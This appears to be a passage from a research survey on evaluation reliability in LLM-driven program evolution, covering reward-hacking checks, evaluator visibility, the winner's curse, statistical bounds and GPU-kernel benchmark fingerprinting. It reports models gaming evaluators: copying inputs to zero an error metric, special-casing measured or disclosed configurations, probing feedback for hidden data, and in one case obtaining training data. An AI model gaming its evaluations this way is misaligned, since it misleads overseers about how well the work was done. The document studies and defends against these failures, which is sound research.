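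Fixed seeds do not make every program repeatable. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) examined 90 final programs that three search methods had evolved for packing and scheduling. Four of them tuned their own parameters when loaded, until a time limit ran out, so their scores depended partly on how busy the machine was. The effect was small, as a second evaluation changed only one of the four scores, by less than 0.001.

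### Google's advice to AlphaEvolve users

The two Google Cloud pages are vendor guidance and include no experiments on how well the measures work. Google Cloud divides tests into three tiers. The first checks whether the code runs and whether the user's security and quality rules allow it to run. The second checks correct behaviour and constraints, and the third measures performance, including validation on separate data for uses such as machine-learning pipelines. Running the tiers in this order avoids wasting compute on performance tests of broken programs. Google Cloud also tells users to calculate the score in code instead of asking a language model for it. This avoids inconsistent judgments, but some qualities, such as how well a text reads, are hard to score in code.

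Google Cloud adds five general checks against reward hacking:

- The evaluator should reject code that uses any of seven Python features, such as `os` and `eval`, that could let it reach outside its task. This only catches known tricks. Python's ordinary `open` function, which reads files, is not on the list. A list of permitted features is safer, and Peng and colleagues later used one that allowed candidates to import only two mathematical modules.
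- It should verify that the code outside the marked block is unchanged. This would have stopped the deletion of Prism's memory limit, but it doesn't test whether the new code inside the block is correct.
- It should run each program twice on the same input and compare the outputs. This exposes programs that rely on random luck, but a program that gives the same wrong answer twice passes, and a sound randomised algorithm fails unless it fixes its own seed.
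- It should be suspicious of programs that finish in microseconds, because they have probably hard-coded the answer. A fast program deserves a closer look, not automatic rejection. The valid expert placement program was over 450 times as fast as the published one, and on a problem with a single target a hard-coded answer is acceptable.
- The scoring logic should be in a separate file that the model cannot see. This makes it harder to write code to fit the scoring, but leaves the faults in place.

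None of the five verifies that a program does its job. The schedule with 3 transactions could have passed them all, since an incomplete schedule needs no forbidden features or randomness. A second-tier test that counts the transactions would have caught it. The page's advice to validate winners on held-out data does test the goal, but it only catches overfitting, since an exploit can score just as well on that data.

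### When the model can read the evaluator

Hiding the evaluator also has a drawback, because its source code specifies precisely what the user wants. Ai and colleagues distinguish the code's task definition and scoring rule, which could help a model write a better algorithm, from its fixed test cases, which could help the model fit those cases.

Ai and colleagues used a signal-processing task to test the effect of exposing the evaluator's source. The evolved program has to smooth a noisy signal without distorting it, and the evaluator combined several measures, such as smoothness and tracking error, over five fixed signals. They ran EvoTrias, an existing system called CORAL with one coding agent, and CORAL with four coding agents, each three times with the evaluator's source readable and three times with it hidden. They then scored each run's final program on the original five signals, on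 25 new signals of the same kinds, and on 20 signals with new shapes, new types of noise and different settings. The table gives the averages across the three set-ups.

| Signals | Evaluator readable | Evaluator hidden | Advantage from reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 used in the search | 0.795 | 0.702 | 0.093 |
| 25 new ones of the same kinds | 0.750 | 0.698 | 0.052 |
| 20 of different kinds | 0.712 | 0.704 | 0.009 |

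The programs from the runs with a hidden evaluator scored about the same on all three sets. The programs from the runs with a visible evaluator lost about 0.045 to overfitting and a further 0.038 to the shift in signal type. Reading the evaluator therefore made programs look much better than they were, but hardly improved their scores on unfamiliar signals.

The average of 0.009 comes from mixed results on the unfamiliar signals. CORAL with one agent kept an advantage of 0.066, while CORAL with four agents and EvoTrias each did worse by 0.020. The two losses may be chance, since EvoTrias averaged 0.733 on the original signals in one experiment and 0.760 in another with apparently the same settings, a difference larger than either loss. The gain of 0.093 is harder to attribute to luck, because all three set-ups improved by at least 0.07. CORAL with one agent may have gained because it had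 the lowest score when the evaluator was hidden, and so had the most to learn from the scoring rule.

One program from a run with a readable evaluator shows how the fitting worked. It sorted each signal into one of the five known families and applied settings that its comments described as tuned to the evaluator's fixed seeds. It also copied the last input value into its output, which set one of the error measures to zero without smoothing anything. This exploit would have worked on all three sets because they shared the same scoring code. Part of the advantage on new signals may therefore come from evaluator error instead of better smoothing.

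The experiment has two other limits. In the runs with a readable evaluator, the prompts also encouraged the model to read the source, so the effect may be smaller where the code is merely accessible. The experiment also had no runs in which the model could read the scoring code but not the test signals, which would have shown whether CORAL's gain would remain without the overfitting.

On circle packing, reading the evaluator changed the score by less than 1%. The task has one target, 26 circles in a square, which the prompt already states, so the evaluator contains no hidden cases to fit. In signal processing, by contrast, the five signals are only samples of the inputs the program should handle. But the packing result is weak evidence by itself, because 1% is a large difference on this problem. In the main comparison by Ai and colleagues with the same language model, five of the six set-ups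 had average scores within 1% of one another.

Hiding the evaluator takes more than an instruction in the prompt. EvoTrias tells the model not to read the evaluator, blocks attempts to open its files and, where possible, runs it as a separate service that returns only validity, a score and summary measures. Peng and colleagues ran candidate programs as ordinary processes and relied on inspecting the records afterwards. They note that enforcing the limits on file access would require the operating system to isolate the programs.

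### How much feedback to return

Even when the source is hidden, each reply from the evaluator reveals something about the search instances. Detailed feedback makes the search faster because a model that learns which case failed, and by how much, can fix that failure directly, but the model can also write a special rule for that case. A single score reveals less per candidate, though the information can still accumulate over thousands of candidates.

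A model can also use the feedback to get data it is not supposed to have. Peng and colleagues audited their reported runs and found that in some the model had tried to learn hidden data from the feedback, but had never succeeded. In an earlier run, which they replaced, the model had obtained training data.

Showing only part of the test can limit the exposure. On a cloud-scheduling task, Cheng and colleagues gave the search detailed statistics from only 30% of the recorded workloads. Georgiev and colleagues found that evolved programs generalised better when AlphaEvolve was given earlier solutions only for small problem sizes. With fewer examples to imitate, a program benefits more from using a general idea.

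A user can also say more about the problem without revealing the test. On a problem related to the Kakeya problem, AlphaEvolve at first produced sets much larger than the best known ones. Georgiev and colleagues then told it how small a set was possible. New runs improved immediately and eventually matched the known result to within a small error term. The hint did not reveal anything about the field sizes in the evaluator.

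Agents can also generate their own test cases. In AgenticEvolve, a language-model agent knows the distribution of the inputs but not the instances in the evaluator, and it can run experiments on inputs it generates before submitting a program. Peng and colleagues compared this with the same system without experiments, using three language models and five runs each. The task was to pack items into as few bins as possible. Experiments reduced the number of bins used in excess of a theoretical minimum from 5.5–6.3% to 3.4–4.5% on the hidden instances, and the improvement carried over to instances not used in the search.

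The experiments made each run roughly 3 to 11 times as expensive in model fees, though no run cost more than a few dollars on average. The method also requires a distribution that the user can write down. If the search instances are 20 days taken from a cluster's log, the user has no formula for the distribution to give the agent, and any day from the log that is available to the agent for experiments can no longer serve as a held-out instance.

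## How selection alone inflates a score

Even with a perfect evaluator, the winning program's search score would usually be too high, because the search keeps the program that did best on a particular set of instances, and doing best on them is partly luck. Evaluator error, E(S) − V(S), would be zero, but the overfitting term, V(S) − V(D), would usually be positive.

### The luckiest of many programs

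Suppose a search produces 1,000 equally good programs. Each would average 70 points over a very large number of instances, but its score on a single instance varies around 70 with a standard deviation of 1 point. Assume for now that the programs' scores are independent of one another. The evaluator scores every program on 5 instances and takes the mean. Averaging over n instances divides the standard deviation by √n, so these means have a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.447 points.

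Any one program is as likely to score below 70 as above it, but the best of 1,000 will almost certainly score above it. If the errors follow a bell curve, the largest of 1,000 errors is on average 3.24 standard deviations above zero, so the winner's score is on average about 3.24 × 0.447 = 1.45 points too high. With 100 instances, the standard deviation falls to 0.1 and the excess to 0.32. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers.

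| Equally good programs | Excess with 5 instances | With 20 | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 | 1.09 | 0.49 |

The excess depends more on the number of instances than on the number of programs. Trying a thousand times as many programs raises it by only half, while cutting the instances from 100 to 5 makes it four and a half times as large. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of leaderboards that rank language models, reports the same square-root pattern, with half the tasks giving about √2 times the bias. Statisticians call this inflation from selection the winner's curse.

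In a real search the programs differ in quality, so the winner is usually both better and luckier than the rest. Suppose the programs' true averages also vary around 70, with a standard deviation of 1 point. With 5 instances, the best measured score would be about 3.55 points above 70, of which an average of 2.96 points would be real and 0.59 would be luck. The search would have found a much better program, but its score would overstate the improvement by a fifth.

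Luck accounts for more of the lead once real improvements become rare. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for a task, keeping a rewrite if it scored better. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites, depending on the set-up, were truly better than the instructions they would have replaced. A candidate that is worse than the current best by one standard error of the comparison still wins about 16% of the time on fresh instances. When it wins, the comparison overstates its merit by 1.53 standard errors on average, so a real loss of one standard error is recorded as a gain of about half a standard error.

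Correlation between the scores of related programs reduces the inflation. A search makes new programs by editing old ones, so many of them share most of their code, and an instance that suits one tends to suit the others. This shared luck raises all their scores together, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest. If any two programs' scores on the same instance have correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so ρ = 0.75 reduces the 1.45 points to 0.72. In Hu and Tang's experiments, about half of the noise in the measured gains was common to all the rewrites from the same round.

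### Searches that build on earlier scores

The calculation so far treats the 1,000 programs as if they were all written before any was scored. In an evolutionary search, earlier scores shape each new program, so the search accumulates information about the particular instances, including their accidental features.

In an invented example, a scheduling program has 100 arbitrary settings, such as which of two equal jobs to run first, and each can be A or B. Neither option is better on average. On any one instance, A changes the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and B changes it by the same amount in the opposite direction. Together, the settings give a standard deviation of √100 × 0.1 = 1 point per instance. If a user writes 100 programs with random settings and averages each one's score over 5 instances, the best score will be about 1.1 points too high.

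Now suppose the search changes one setting at a time and keeps whichever option scores higher on the 5 instances. Each choice raises the score by 0.036 points on average, too little to notice, but 100 such choices raise it by 3.6 points. On new instances, the program is no better than when it started. The search scored only about 100 programs, yet it inflated the score more than twice as much as picking the best of 1,000 unrelated programs would have.

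Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, describe how inaccurate scores can become when k models are tested on the same n examples. If the models are chosen without looking at the test set, the error is at most on the order of √(log k / n). If each choice can depend on earlier scores, a simple strategy can produce a bias as large as √(k / n). For a fixed n, increasing k from 100 to 10,000 raises the first quantity by about 40% and makes the second ten times as large.

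Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that once a search reuses its test items, the winner's reported score may not match its performance on new ones.

Hu and Tang measured the gap in loops that ran for 20 rounds. In each round, a model wrote four rewrites of its instructions, and the loop scored them on the same items every time. In four set-ups, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on 600 held-out items when the loop reused 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it reused 256. Some loops started from instructions that were already good. When these reused 16 items, the score rose by 12.5 points on sorting questions by type, although true accuracy fell by 2.2 points, and by 14.1 points on sorting bank customers' queries, where true accuracy did not change.

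An inflated score doesn't always mean a worse result. Hu and Tang also ran GEPA, which evolves prompts as well as code, with 16, 64 and 256 validation items and the same budget of model calls. On the question-sorting task, the real gains were 18.5, 20.4 and 19.0 points. Small sets gave misleading scores but left more of the budget for trying candidates. Another prompt optimiser, MIPROv2, gained more with 256 items (11.4 points) than with 16 (5.8 points).

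A lucky score can also hold back later progress. A program whose score is 3 points too high will keep out a newcomer that is really 2 points better, unless the newcomer is lucky too. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their evidence for it is indirect, and drawing new items for every round in one set-up did not improve the final result. With only three runs, that test could have missed a modest effect. All their experiments were on prompts, so the effect sizes may differ for evolved code.

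### An upper bound on the inflation

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, adapts known results on reused data to give a limit that holds for any search, whatever the language model does. The limit is a margin r:

r = B · √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) )

- N is the number of search instances, which the user must draw independently and at random from the distribution of interest.
- B is the range of possible scores on one instance, for example 100 if scores go from 0 to 100.
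- k is the total number of bits of feedback that the search receives. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether a new program beat the current best.
- β is the risk of error that the user accepts, for example 0.05.

With probability at least 1 − β, no program scored during the search has a true average more than r below its measured score.

The proof lists every program the search could produce, and this list is fixed before anyone draws the instances. The language model's random choices don't depend on the instances, so the proof can treat them as already made. The first program doesn't depend on any feedback. The evaluator returns one bit after each program, so there are two possible second programs, four possible third programs, and so on. Ten rounds give 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible programs, or 1,024 with the starting program. The formula allows for 2,048,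 so it is slightly looser than necessary.

The tree was complete before anyone drew the instances, so each program in it is independent of them, and its measured score is an ordinary average of a random sample. For such averages, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of overstating the truth by more than r to e^(−2Nr²/B²). The chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so the chance that any of the 2^(k+1) programs has a score overstated by more than r is at most 2^(k+1) · e^(−2Nr²/B²). Setting this bound equal to β and solving for r gives the formula. The real search follows one path through the tree, so the guarantee covers every program it scores.

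Gallego works through a search of 10 rounds with one bit each, 3 instances and β = 0.05. Here (k + 1) ln 2 is 7.62 and ln(1/β) is 3.00. Their sum, 10.62, divided by 2N = 6 is 1.77, and the square root is 1.33, so r = 1.33B. On a scale from 0 to 100, this guarantees only that a program with a score of 90 has a true average of at least −43, which is uninformative because no average can be below 0. Reducing the margin to 0.1B takes 10.62 / (2 × 0.01), or about 530 instances.

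In Gallego's own experiments, the evaluator returned three measured speeds per round instead of one bit. At 64 bits each, these total 1,920 bits over 10 rounds, so a margin of 0.1B takes about 67,000 instances. That figure assumes that the evaluator still returns only three numbers per round. If it returned a separate score for each instance, k would grow in proportion to N, and the margin would stay near 15B however many instances the user added.

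Counting all 64 bits is pessimistic, though. If the evaluator rounded each speed to one of 128 values, it would return 7 bits per speed, and about 7,500 instances would be enough.

The proof requires so many instances mostly because each program can depend on earlier feedback. For 1,000 programs fixed in advance, it has to cover only those programs instead of a tree of possible ones, and a margin of 0.1B takes about 500 instances. For a search of 1,000 rounds with one bit of feedback each, the same margin takes about 35,000.

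### A search that comes close to the bound

An upper bound could be far too cautious, so Gallego also proves a lower bound by constructing a search whose score inflates at nearly the same rate. The construction assumes that programs can sort instances into m equally common groups and treat the groups differently. For any choice of groups, some program must score σ points above a base score on those groups and σ points below it on the others.

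In a sample of 48 instances from 12 groups, each group has 4 instances on average, but some have more by chance. The search takes the groups in pairs and uses a reference program that gets the base score on every instance. For groups 1 and 2, it submits a program that scores above the base on group 1 and below it by the same amount on group 2. If this program beats the reference, the sample contains more instances of group 1. Six comparisons cover all 12 groups. The final program does well on the larger group of each pair and badly on the smaller one.

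Its true average is exactly the base score, because the groups are equally common in the distribution and the gains and losses cancel, but they don't on the 48 instances. If group 1 has 5 instances and group 2 has 3, and σ is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, that pair alone raises the measured score by (5 − 3) × 50 / 48, or about 2 points.

The theorem guarantees an average inflation of at least (σ/8)√(m/N) when m is at most N/4. That is about 3 points in this example, though Gallego's simulation gave about 14. For the same six bits and 48 instances, the upper bound with β = 0.05 is 29 points, about twice the simulated inflation. The number of comparisons is m/2, so the inflation grows with √(k/N), as the upper bound does. A better proof could therefore tighten the upper bound only by a constant factor.

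Computer programs can easily satisfy the assumption, because they can read the size of their input and branch on it. In the GPU experiments in the same paper, language models wrote such branches without any prompting to cheat. Even if no input ever occurs twice, a program can sort inputs into ranges, such as small, medium and large.

The constructed search is unusual, however. Under the same assumption, some program does well on every group, and it would deservedly score higher on the 48 instances. A search that simply maximised the score would select that program if it could find it. The theorem proves that a score can mislead by this much, but not how often an ordinary search will produce such a score.

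### Instances that nobody drew at random

Both theorems require randomly drawn instances, but people usually choose benchmark configurations by hand. Each GPU task in Gallego's paper had three fixed configurations, so the margin of 1.33B illustrates the formula and is not a measurement of those tasks. Three instances are also too few to meet the lower bound's condition on m.

Gallego rightly warns that a fixed list makes inflation worse, because a program can recognise each configuration exactly, and then only the range B limits it. This also means that 530 instances is not a safe target for someone who picks them by hand. If all 530 problem sizes were powers of two, a program could be fast on every one of them and slow on all other sizes. The formula would not apply, because those sizes are not a random sample of the ones the user cares about.

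### Evidence from reused test sets

For years, thousands of machine learning researchers have tuned models against the same few test sets. *The Ladder* (2015), by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, addresses this problem in competitions on Kaggle, where teams submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Competitors had complained on Kaggle's forums that some public scores were too high compared with the final ones.

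In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested two of the most heavily reused sets, the image collections ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They gathered new images, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

Reuse of the test images is an unlikely cause of the drop. The newest models lost the least accuracy, but they should have lost the most if reuse were to blame, since their designers had years of earlier results to build on. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with 1.1 extra points on the new images for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images, which is a distribution shift. When they selected the new ImageNet images that human annotators had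 matched to their labels most consistently, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original set. They could not rule out that reuse had inflated every model's original score by about the same amount.

Kaggle's data don't have that problem. Kaggle normally splits each test set at random, shows competitors their scores on one part, and ranks them at the end on the other. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions, and found little overfitting. The top tenth of submissions showed more signs of it, but the effect was typically below one percentage point. The exceptions mostly had test sets that were very small or not split at random. One public test set had 90 examples, and another competition's data came from only seven people. For competitions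 scored by accuracy, Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is less reassuring and warns that competitors can easily overfit a public leaderboard. But its examples include the competitions with the largest average gaps between public and private scores, so the effect could still be small in most competitions.

Mania and colleagues offer a reason the damage was so small. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on an image 85% of the time, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Chance tends to raise or lower the scores of similar models together, so trying many of them is less risky than the standard bound implies. They calculated that ImageNet's test set could safely rank about four times as many models as that bound allows.

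### Why program search may be different

Evolved programs also resemble their parents, so part of this reassurance should apply to them. But a one-line edit can add a special case for a single search instance and leave everything else unchanged. A Kaggle competitor would find that hard to do because the test labels are secret.

The number of instances also differs greatly. *EPOCH* (2026), a system for evolving heuristics, used four training instances for packing items into bins as they arrive. The signal-processing task had five signals. A large packing problem can contain thousands of items, so random variation among them partly averages out. One such instance therefore gives more information than one image, but four are still few.

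The most important difference is probably that a program search often has no data other than its search instances, so those instances shape the program itself. An image classifier learns from separate training images, and its designers use the test set only to choose between finished models. The search instances are therefore closer to training data than to a reused test set, and a classifier's accuracy on its training images is not a reliable measure of its accuracy on new ones. The search also often gets more detailed feedback, since many evaluators return a score for each instance and not just an overall result.

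When tested directly, evolved programs have overfit less than the bounds allow. The mackerel-catching program scored only slightly lower on fresh maps. The signal-processing programs that evolved without access to the evaluator's source did about as well on new signals of the same kinds, and Peng and colleagues' bin-packing programs kept their advantage on fresh sequences.

Hu and Tang's much larger gaps are probably due in part to their scoring. Each answer was marked right or wrong, so at an accuracy between 50% and 80% the standard deviation is 40 to 50 points for one item and 10 to 12 points for an average of 16 items. Luck has less effect on a score that varies little between instances.

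The problem appeared in automated program repair, the field that produced GenProg, before language models wrote the code. A repair system takes a faulty program and its tests, and searches for a change, called a patch, that makes every test pass. Martinez, Xuan and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, ran three such systems on 224 real bugs. The systems found 84 patches that passed all the tests, covering 47 of the bugs. Martinez and colleagues examined each patch by hand and judged 11 correct and 61 incorrect. They could not decide about the other 12.

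The four programs had over 12,000 tests in total, but that doesn't help if few of them run the faulty code. One of the three systems could only delete or skip code. Martinez and colleagues included it because a bug that seems to disappear when the program loses a feature suggests that no test checks that feature properly. Repair researchers call all these incorrect patches overfitted, but some are exploits, which pass because a test's check is too weak, as with GenProg's empty list.

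## Programs that recognise the benchmark's configurations

When a benchmark has only a few fixed instances, a program that can tell them apart can fit them without luck. Benchmarks for GPU code often run each kernel (a GPU program) at only a few configurations, which are settings such as the problem size or the prime number used in the arithmetic. The kernel receives these settings as inputs, so its code can include a special case that applies only when the size is, say, 256.

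Fingerprinting is behaviour that depends on recognising the configuration or instance being scored. It lies between overfitting and evaluator exploitation. As in overfitting, the evaluator measures correctly and the program really is that fast on the measured cases, so E(S) − V(S) is zero and a different configuration can reveal the problem. But a fingerprint can be as precisely targeted as an exploit, with one line that checks for the measured case, whereas overfitting usually builds up from many small accidents. The signal-processing program fingerprinted its inputs by sorting each signal into one of the evaluator's five families.

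### Three measured configurations and one hidden one

To prove how far a score can mislead, Gallego assumed that programs can tell instances apart. Gallego also tested whether evolved programs do this in practice, using 22 tasks for Apple's GPUs. Ten are scientific, such as simulating waves or the motion of molecules, and come from an earlier paper, *Metal-Sci* (2026). The other twelve are cryptographic, such as hashing many messages at once. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each worked on every task, and 65 of the 66 runs finished.

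Each run began with a working program and usually lasted 10 to 15 rounds. In each round, the model read the best program so far and the results of the last attempt, then wrote a new version, which replaced the best one only if it scored higher. The evaluator ran each version on three configurations and measured its speed on each as a fraction of the chip's theoretical maximum. The score was the geometric mean of the three fractions, or zero if any answer was wrong. The model saw the speed and correctness for each configuration.

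Every task also had a fourth configuration with a new size, parameter or kind of data. The evaluator ran it once, after the search ended. The task descriptions called for general code that reads its parameters when it runs.

Gallego counted a run as a win if the final program was at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting one on the measured configurations. The win carried over if the program also gave correct answers and reached a 1.05 speedup on the held-out configuration. Of 53 wins, 16 (30%) did not carry over.

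Some speedups held when the configuration changed substantially. Opus's program for a calculation on elliptic curves was 2.70 times as fast as the starting program on the benchmark's curve and 2.71 times as fast on a different curve. It reads the curve's prime number from its input and has no code specific to any curve.

### How the programs fitted the measured cases

Most of the failures came from tuning the code that handles the measured configurations and neglecting the rest. In sumcheck, a step in some cryptographic proofs, the program multiplies entries from d tables and adds up the products. All three measured configurations had d = 2, while the held-out one had d = 3 and a different prime. In the fourth round, Opus added a branch for d = 2 that uses only three multiplications per pair of entries, and left a general loop for every other value of d. The winning program was 8.14 times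 as fast as the starting one on the measured configurations, but slower on the held-out one, at 0.90 times the starting program's speed.

GPT-5.5 did something similar for a three-dimensional Fourier transform, which breaks data down into frequencies. It wrote fast routines for cubes with sides of 32, 64 and 128, and used a textbook formula for every other size. On the held-out cube, with sides of 256, that formula does about 32 times as much arithmetic per output as the starting program. The new program ran at 2.95 times the starting program's speed on the measured sizes and 0.23 times its speed on the held-out one.

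Tuning can have the same effect without adding a condition that a search of the code would find. Carry-less multiplication, used in some encryption schemes, multiplies binary numbers without carrying digits between columns. Opus rewrote a shared routine so that each copy keeps a table of 16 entries. For the measured 128-bit products, each GPU thread uses three copies, and the program was 2.10 times as fast as the starting one. The held-out case has 256-bit products and needs 15 copies per thread. Their tables do not fit in the registers, the chip's fastest storage, and the program ran at 0.34 times the starting program's speed.

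Gallego classifies this case as fingerprinting too, but the program never checks which configuration it has been given. Opus never mentioned the 256-bit case in ten rounds of reasoning. The routine suited the only conditions under which anyone had timed it, which is closer to ordinary overfitting.

In two other failures, the program gave wrong answers in a branch that no measured configuration used. One task, a cryptographic lookup, lets the user choose between two prime numbers, and the search measured only one. Gemini's program was 36.5 times as fast on that prime, but its code for the other prime contained a constant of about nine billion that was wrong by 5, so the held-out answers failed the check. GPT-5.5 used the correct constant, and its program was 46.0 times as fast on the measured configurations and 27.2 times as fast on the held-out ones.

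The other wrong answer came from a program that draws random samples in d dimensions. The search measured d = 8, 16 and 32, and Opus wrote a separate fast version for each. The program used the version for 32 for every other value, including the held-out value of 24. It was 10.6 times as fast on the measured cases, but at d = 24 the covariances of its samples were about ten standard deviations from the correct values. Common tests of model-written GPU code could miss such an error. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that the benchmarks KernelBench, TritonBench and GEAK each check a given kernel at one fixed input shape.

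A program can also overfit to the statistics of the measured data without special-casing any configuration. One task adds points on a curve into thousands of buckets. The measured data spread the points evenly, so Gemini assigned each bucket to a single processing lane. In the held-out data, one bucket received about 38% of the points, and no setting indicated this change to the program. That bucket's lane had to add its points one at a time while the others were idle, and the speed-up fell from 6.87 to 1.02.

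Finally, four winning programs had a branch for the held-out configuration itself, which the descriptions of three cryptographic tasks had named by mistake. One description specified the SHAKE128 variant for the held-out test of a hash function, and Gemini's winning program contained a branch labelled as the fast path for SHAKE128. The program was 10.4 times as fast on the measured variant and 15.7 times as fast on SHAKE128. All four programs passed the held-out test and count among the 37 wins that carried over, although the test no longer measured how they would do on an unfamiliar case.

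### Removing the held-out case from the task text

To test whether the disclosure caused these branches, Gallego ran the three tasks again with each model, once with the original description and once with the held-out case removed from it. With the original description, four of the nine winning programs had a branch for the held-out case, compared with one when the case was removed.

That exception was GPT-5.5's program for computing chains of hashes. It had tuned branches for a range of output lengths, including the held-out length of 32 bytes, which a well-known signature scheme uses. The guess was useful, since the program was 20.8 times as fast on the held-out case. But hiding a configuration gives little protection if the model can guess it from public standards.

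The effect on the held-out results is less clear. Seven of the nine programs passed the held-out test with the original description, and eight passed with the edited one. Gallego argues that the disclosure had hidden a failure on the Kyber task, a calculation from an encryption standard. The held-out case for this task uses a different prime. GPT-5.5's program was 2.31 times as fast on that prime when the description named it, and 0.68 times as fast when it did not.

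The other two models did the opposite on the same task. Their programs ran at 2.29 (Opus) and 2.17 (Gemini) times the starting speed on the held-out prime when the description did not name it. When the description named the prime, Opus's program gave wrong answers on it and Gemini's slowed to 0.54 times the starting speed. The main experiment also used the description that names the prime, but there both models' programs were faster on it, at 2.21 and 3.96 times the starting speed. The same model can therefore succeed or fail on this task with identical instructions, so GPT-5.5's change from 2.31 to 0.68 could be chance.

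The experiment gives good evidence that models will write a special case for a configuration they have read about, but much weaker evidence that the disclosure improved their held-out results.

### What the 30% includes

The 16 failures differ widely in cause and severity. The table gives Gallego's classification, and its last row covers the four programs that passed by using the disclosed case. The right-hand column gives speed on the held-out configuration as a multiple of the starting program's speed.

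| What happened | Programs | Held-out result |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned code for the measured case, neglected code for others | 9 | 0.23, 0.34, and seven from 0.88 to 1.01 |
| Wrong answers in code that the search never ran | 2 | Both invalid |
| Strategy suited to the measured data or sizes | 3 | 0.94, 0.97 and 1.02 |
| Hardware limit | 2 | 1.00 and 1.01 |
| Branch for the disclosed held-out case | 4, all counted as carrying over | 4.08 to 16.3 |

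The two failures caused by hardware limits are harmless. In a wave simulation, Opus's program was 1.26 times as fast as the starting program on the measured sizes, but on the held-out size both ran at 97% of the speed that the chip's memory allows, which left little room for a difference. Without these two cases, 14 of the 53 wins (26%) failed for reasons connected with the program.

In 12 of the 16 failures, the evolved program ran at between 0.88 and 1.02 times the starting speed on the held-out configuration. The user would have lost the promised gain but been little worse off than with the original program. The other four failures, about 8% of the wins, were severe. Two were large slowdowns and two were wrong answers.

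On the scientific tasks, some of the small slowdowns may be measurement noise. In Gallego's earlier paper, neither Opus nor GPT-5.5 found an improvement on a heat-flow task, so each run's final program was the unchanged starting program. Its held-out speed should have been 1.00 times the starting speed, but the measured ratios were 0.86 and 0.82. Five of the 12 mild failures are on tasks from the same suite. Two of these, on simulating magnetic materials, had speedups of only 1.09 and 1.13, which errors of this size could easily hide on the held-out configuration. On most of the cryptographic tasks that Gallego checked, however, repeated measurements of the score varied by less than 1%, so a result like 0.90 on sumcheck is probably real.

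Some speed-ups that count as carrying over also shrank a lot. Opus's speed-up fell from 44.0 to 4.80 on the lookup task and from 8.36 to 1.18 on the bucket task, but both still passed because they are above 1.05. The 30% figure therefore leaves out some of the gains that disappeared, and it should not be read as a rate of cheating.

The 30% rate is uncertain. Treating the 53 wins as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 20% to 44%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the same tasks appear up to three times, once per model. Gallego used one chip, an Apple M1 Pro, and the rate comes from one run per task and model. The count could also have been different with other starting programs, other measured configurations or another hidden configuration.

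The classification also depends on a language model. Claude Fable 5 assigned each failure a cause, citing a specific piece of code or set of measurements, and a second language-model pass repeated the work without seeing the first set of causes. The two passes agreed on the cause for 15 of 21 programs, and on whether the program had gamed the benchmark for 18 of 21. They disagreed mostly about borderline cases, such as whether a small slowdown was overfitting or noise.

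Gallego also repeated three of Opus's cryptographic runs. The hash-chain speedup again carried over to held-out configurations, with almost identical speeds. On sumcheck, the new winning program was 5.3 times as fast on the measured configurations and 0.89 times as fast on held-out ones, close to the original 0.90. This program had no branch for d = 2, but Opus had improved multiplication only for the measured prime. On carry-less multiplication, none of Opus's ten new programs was faster than the starting one, so there was no speedup to test on held-out configurations.

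Gallego concludes from this that new runs reproduced the gap between measured and held-out performance wherever the original runs had one. That is true of sumcheck, but the new run on carry-less multiplication produced no win and therefore no gap. One repeat in two cases is too little to show that such gaps come from the task rather than the particular run.

Other evidence suggests that how often programs use such shortcuts depends on the setting. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) adds hidden tests to KernelBench, where a model normally writes a kernel in a single attempt. The hidden tests caught only a small set of shortcuts that the standard checks missed. Repeated selection on three configurations may make shortcuts more common, but the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect.

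### Is it cheating?

The prompts explained how the evaluator calculated the score and asked for a faster program that met the task description. None told a model to game the benchmark. Some replies described the result as tuned for the test. Opus's note on sumcheck called d = 2 "the benchmark case", and GPT-5.5 justified a shortcut for one grid size with the words "since the benchmark sizes are already known".

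Writing a fast path for a common case is ordinary engineering, and it is a good choice if the user meets that case most of the time. If a user's work mixes the measured and held-out cases, Opus's sumcheck program takes longer overall than the original only when the original would spend more than about 89% of its time on the held-out case. For GPT-5.5's Fourier transform, the threshold is about 16%. Both programs have the same kind of branch, but GPT-5.5's code for the held-out case is so slow that a modest share of such inputs cancels the gain.

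Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-fficiency*, likewise note that expert programmers often accept optimisations aimed at one workload in heavily used software. Their benchmark tests whether language-model agents can speed up a slow workload in one of nine Python libraries. The agents tended to make small, input-specific changes where experts made structural ones. Such changes could still count, but the benchmark rejects code that inspects the call stack to detect an evaluation, because that would not benefit any real user.

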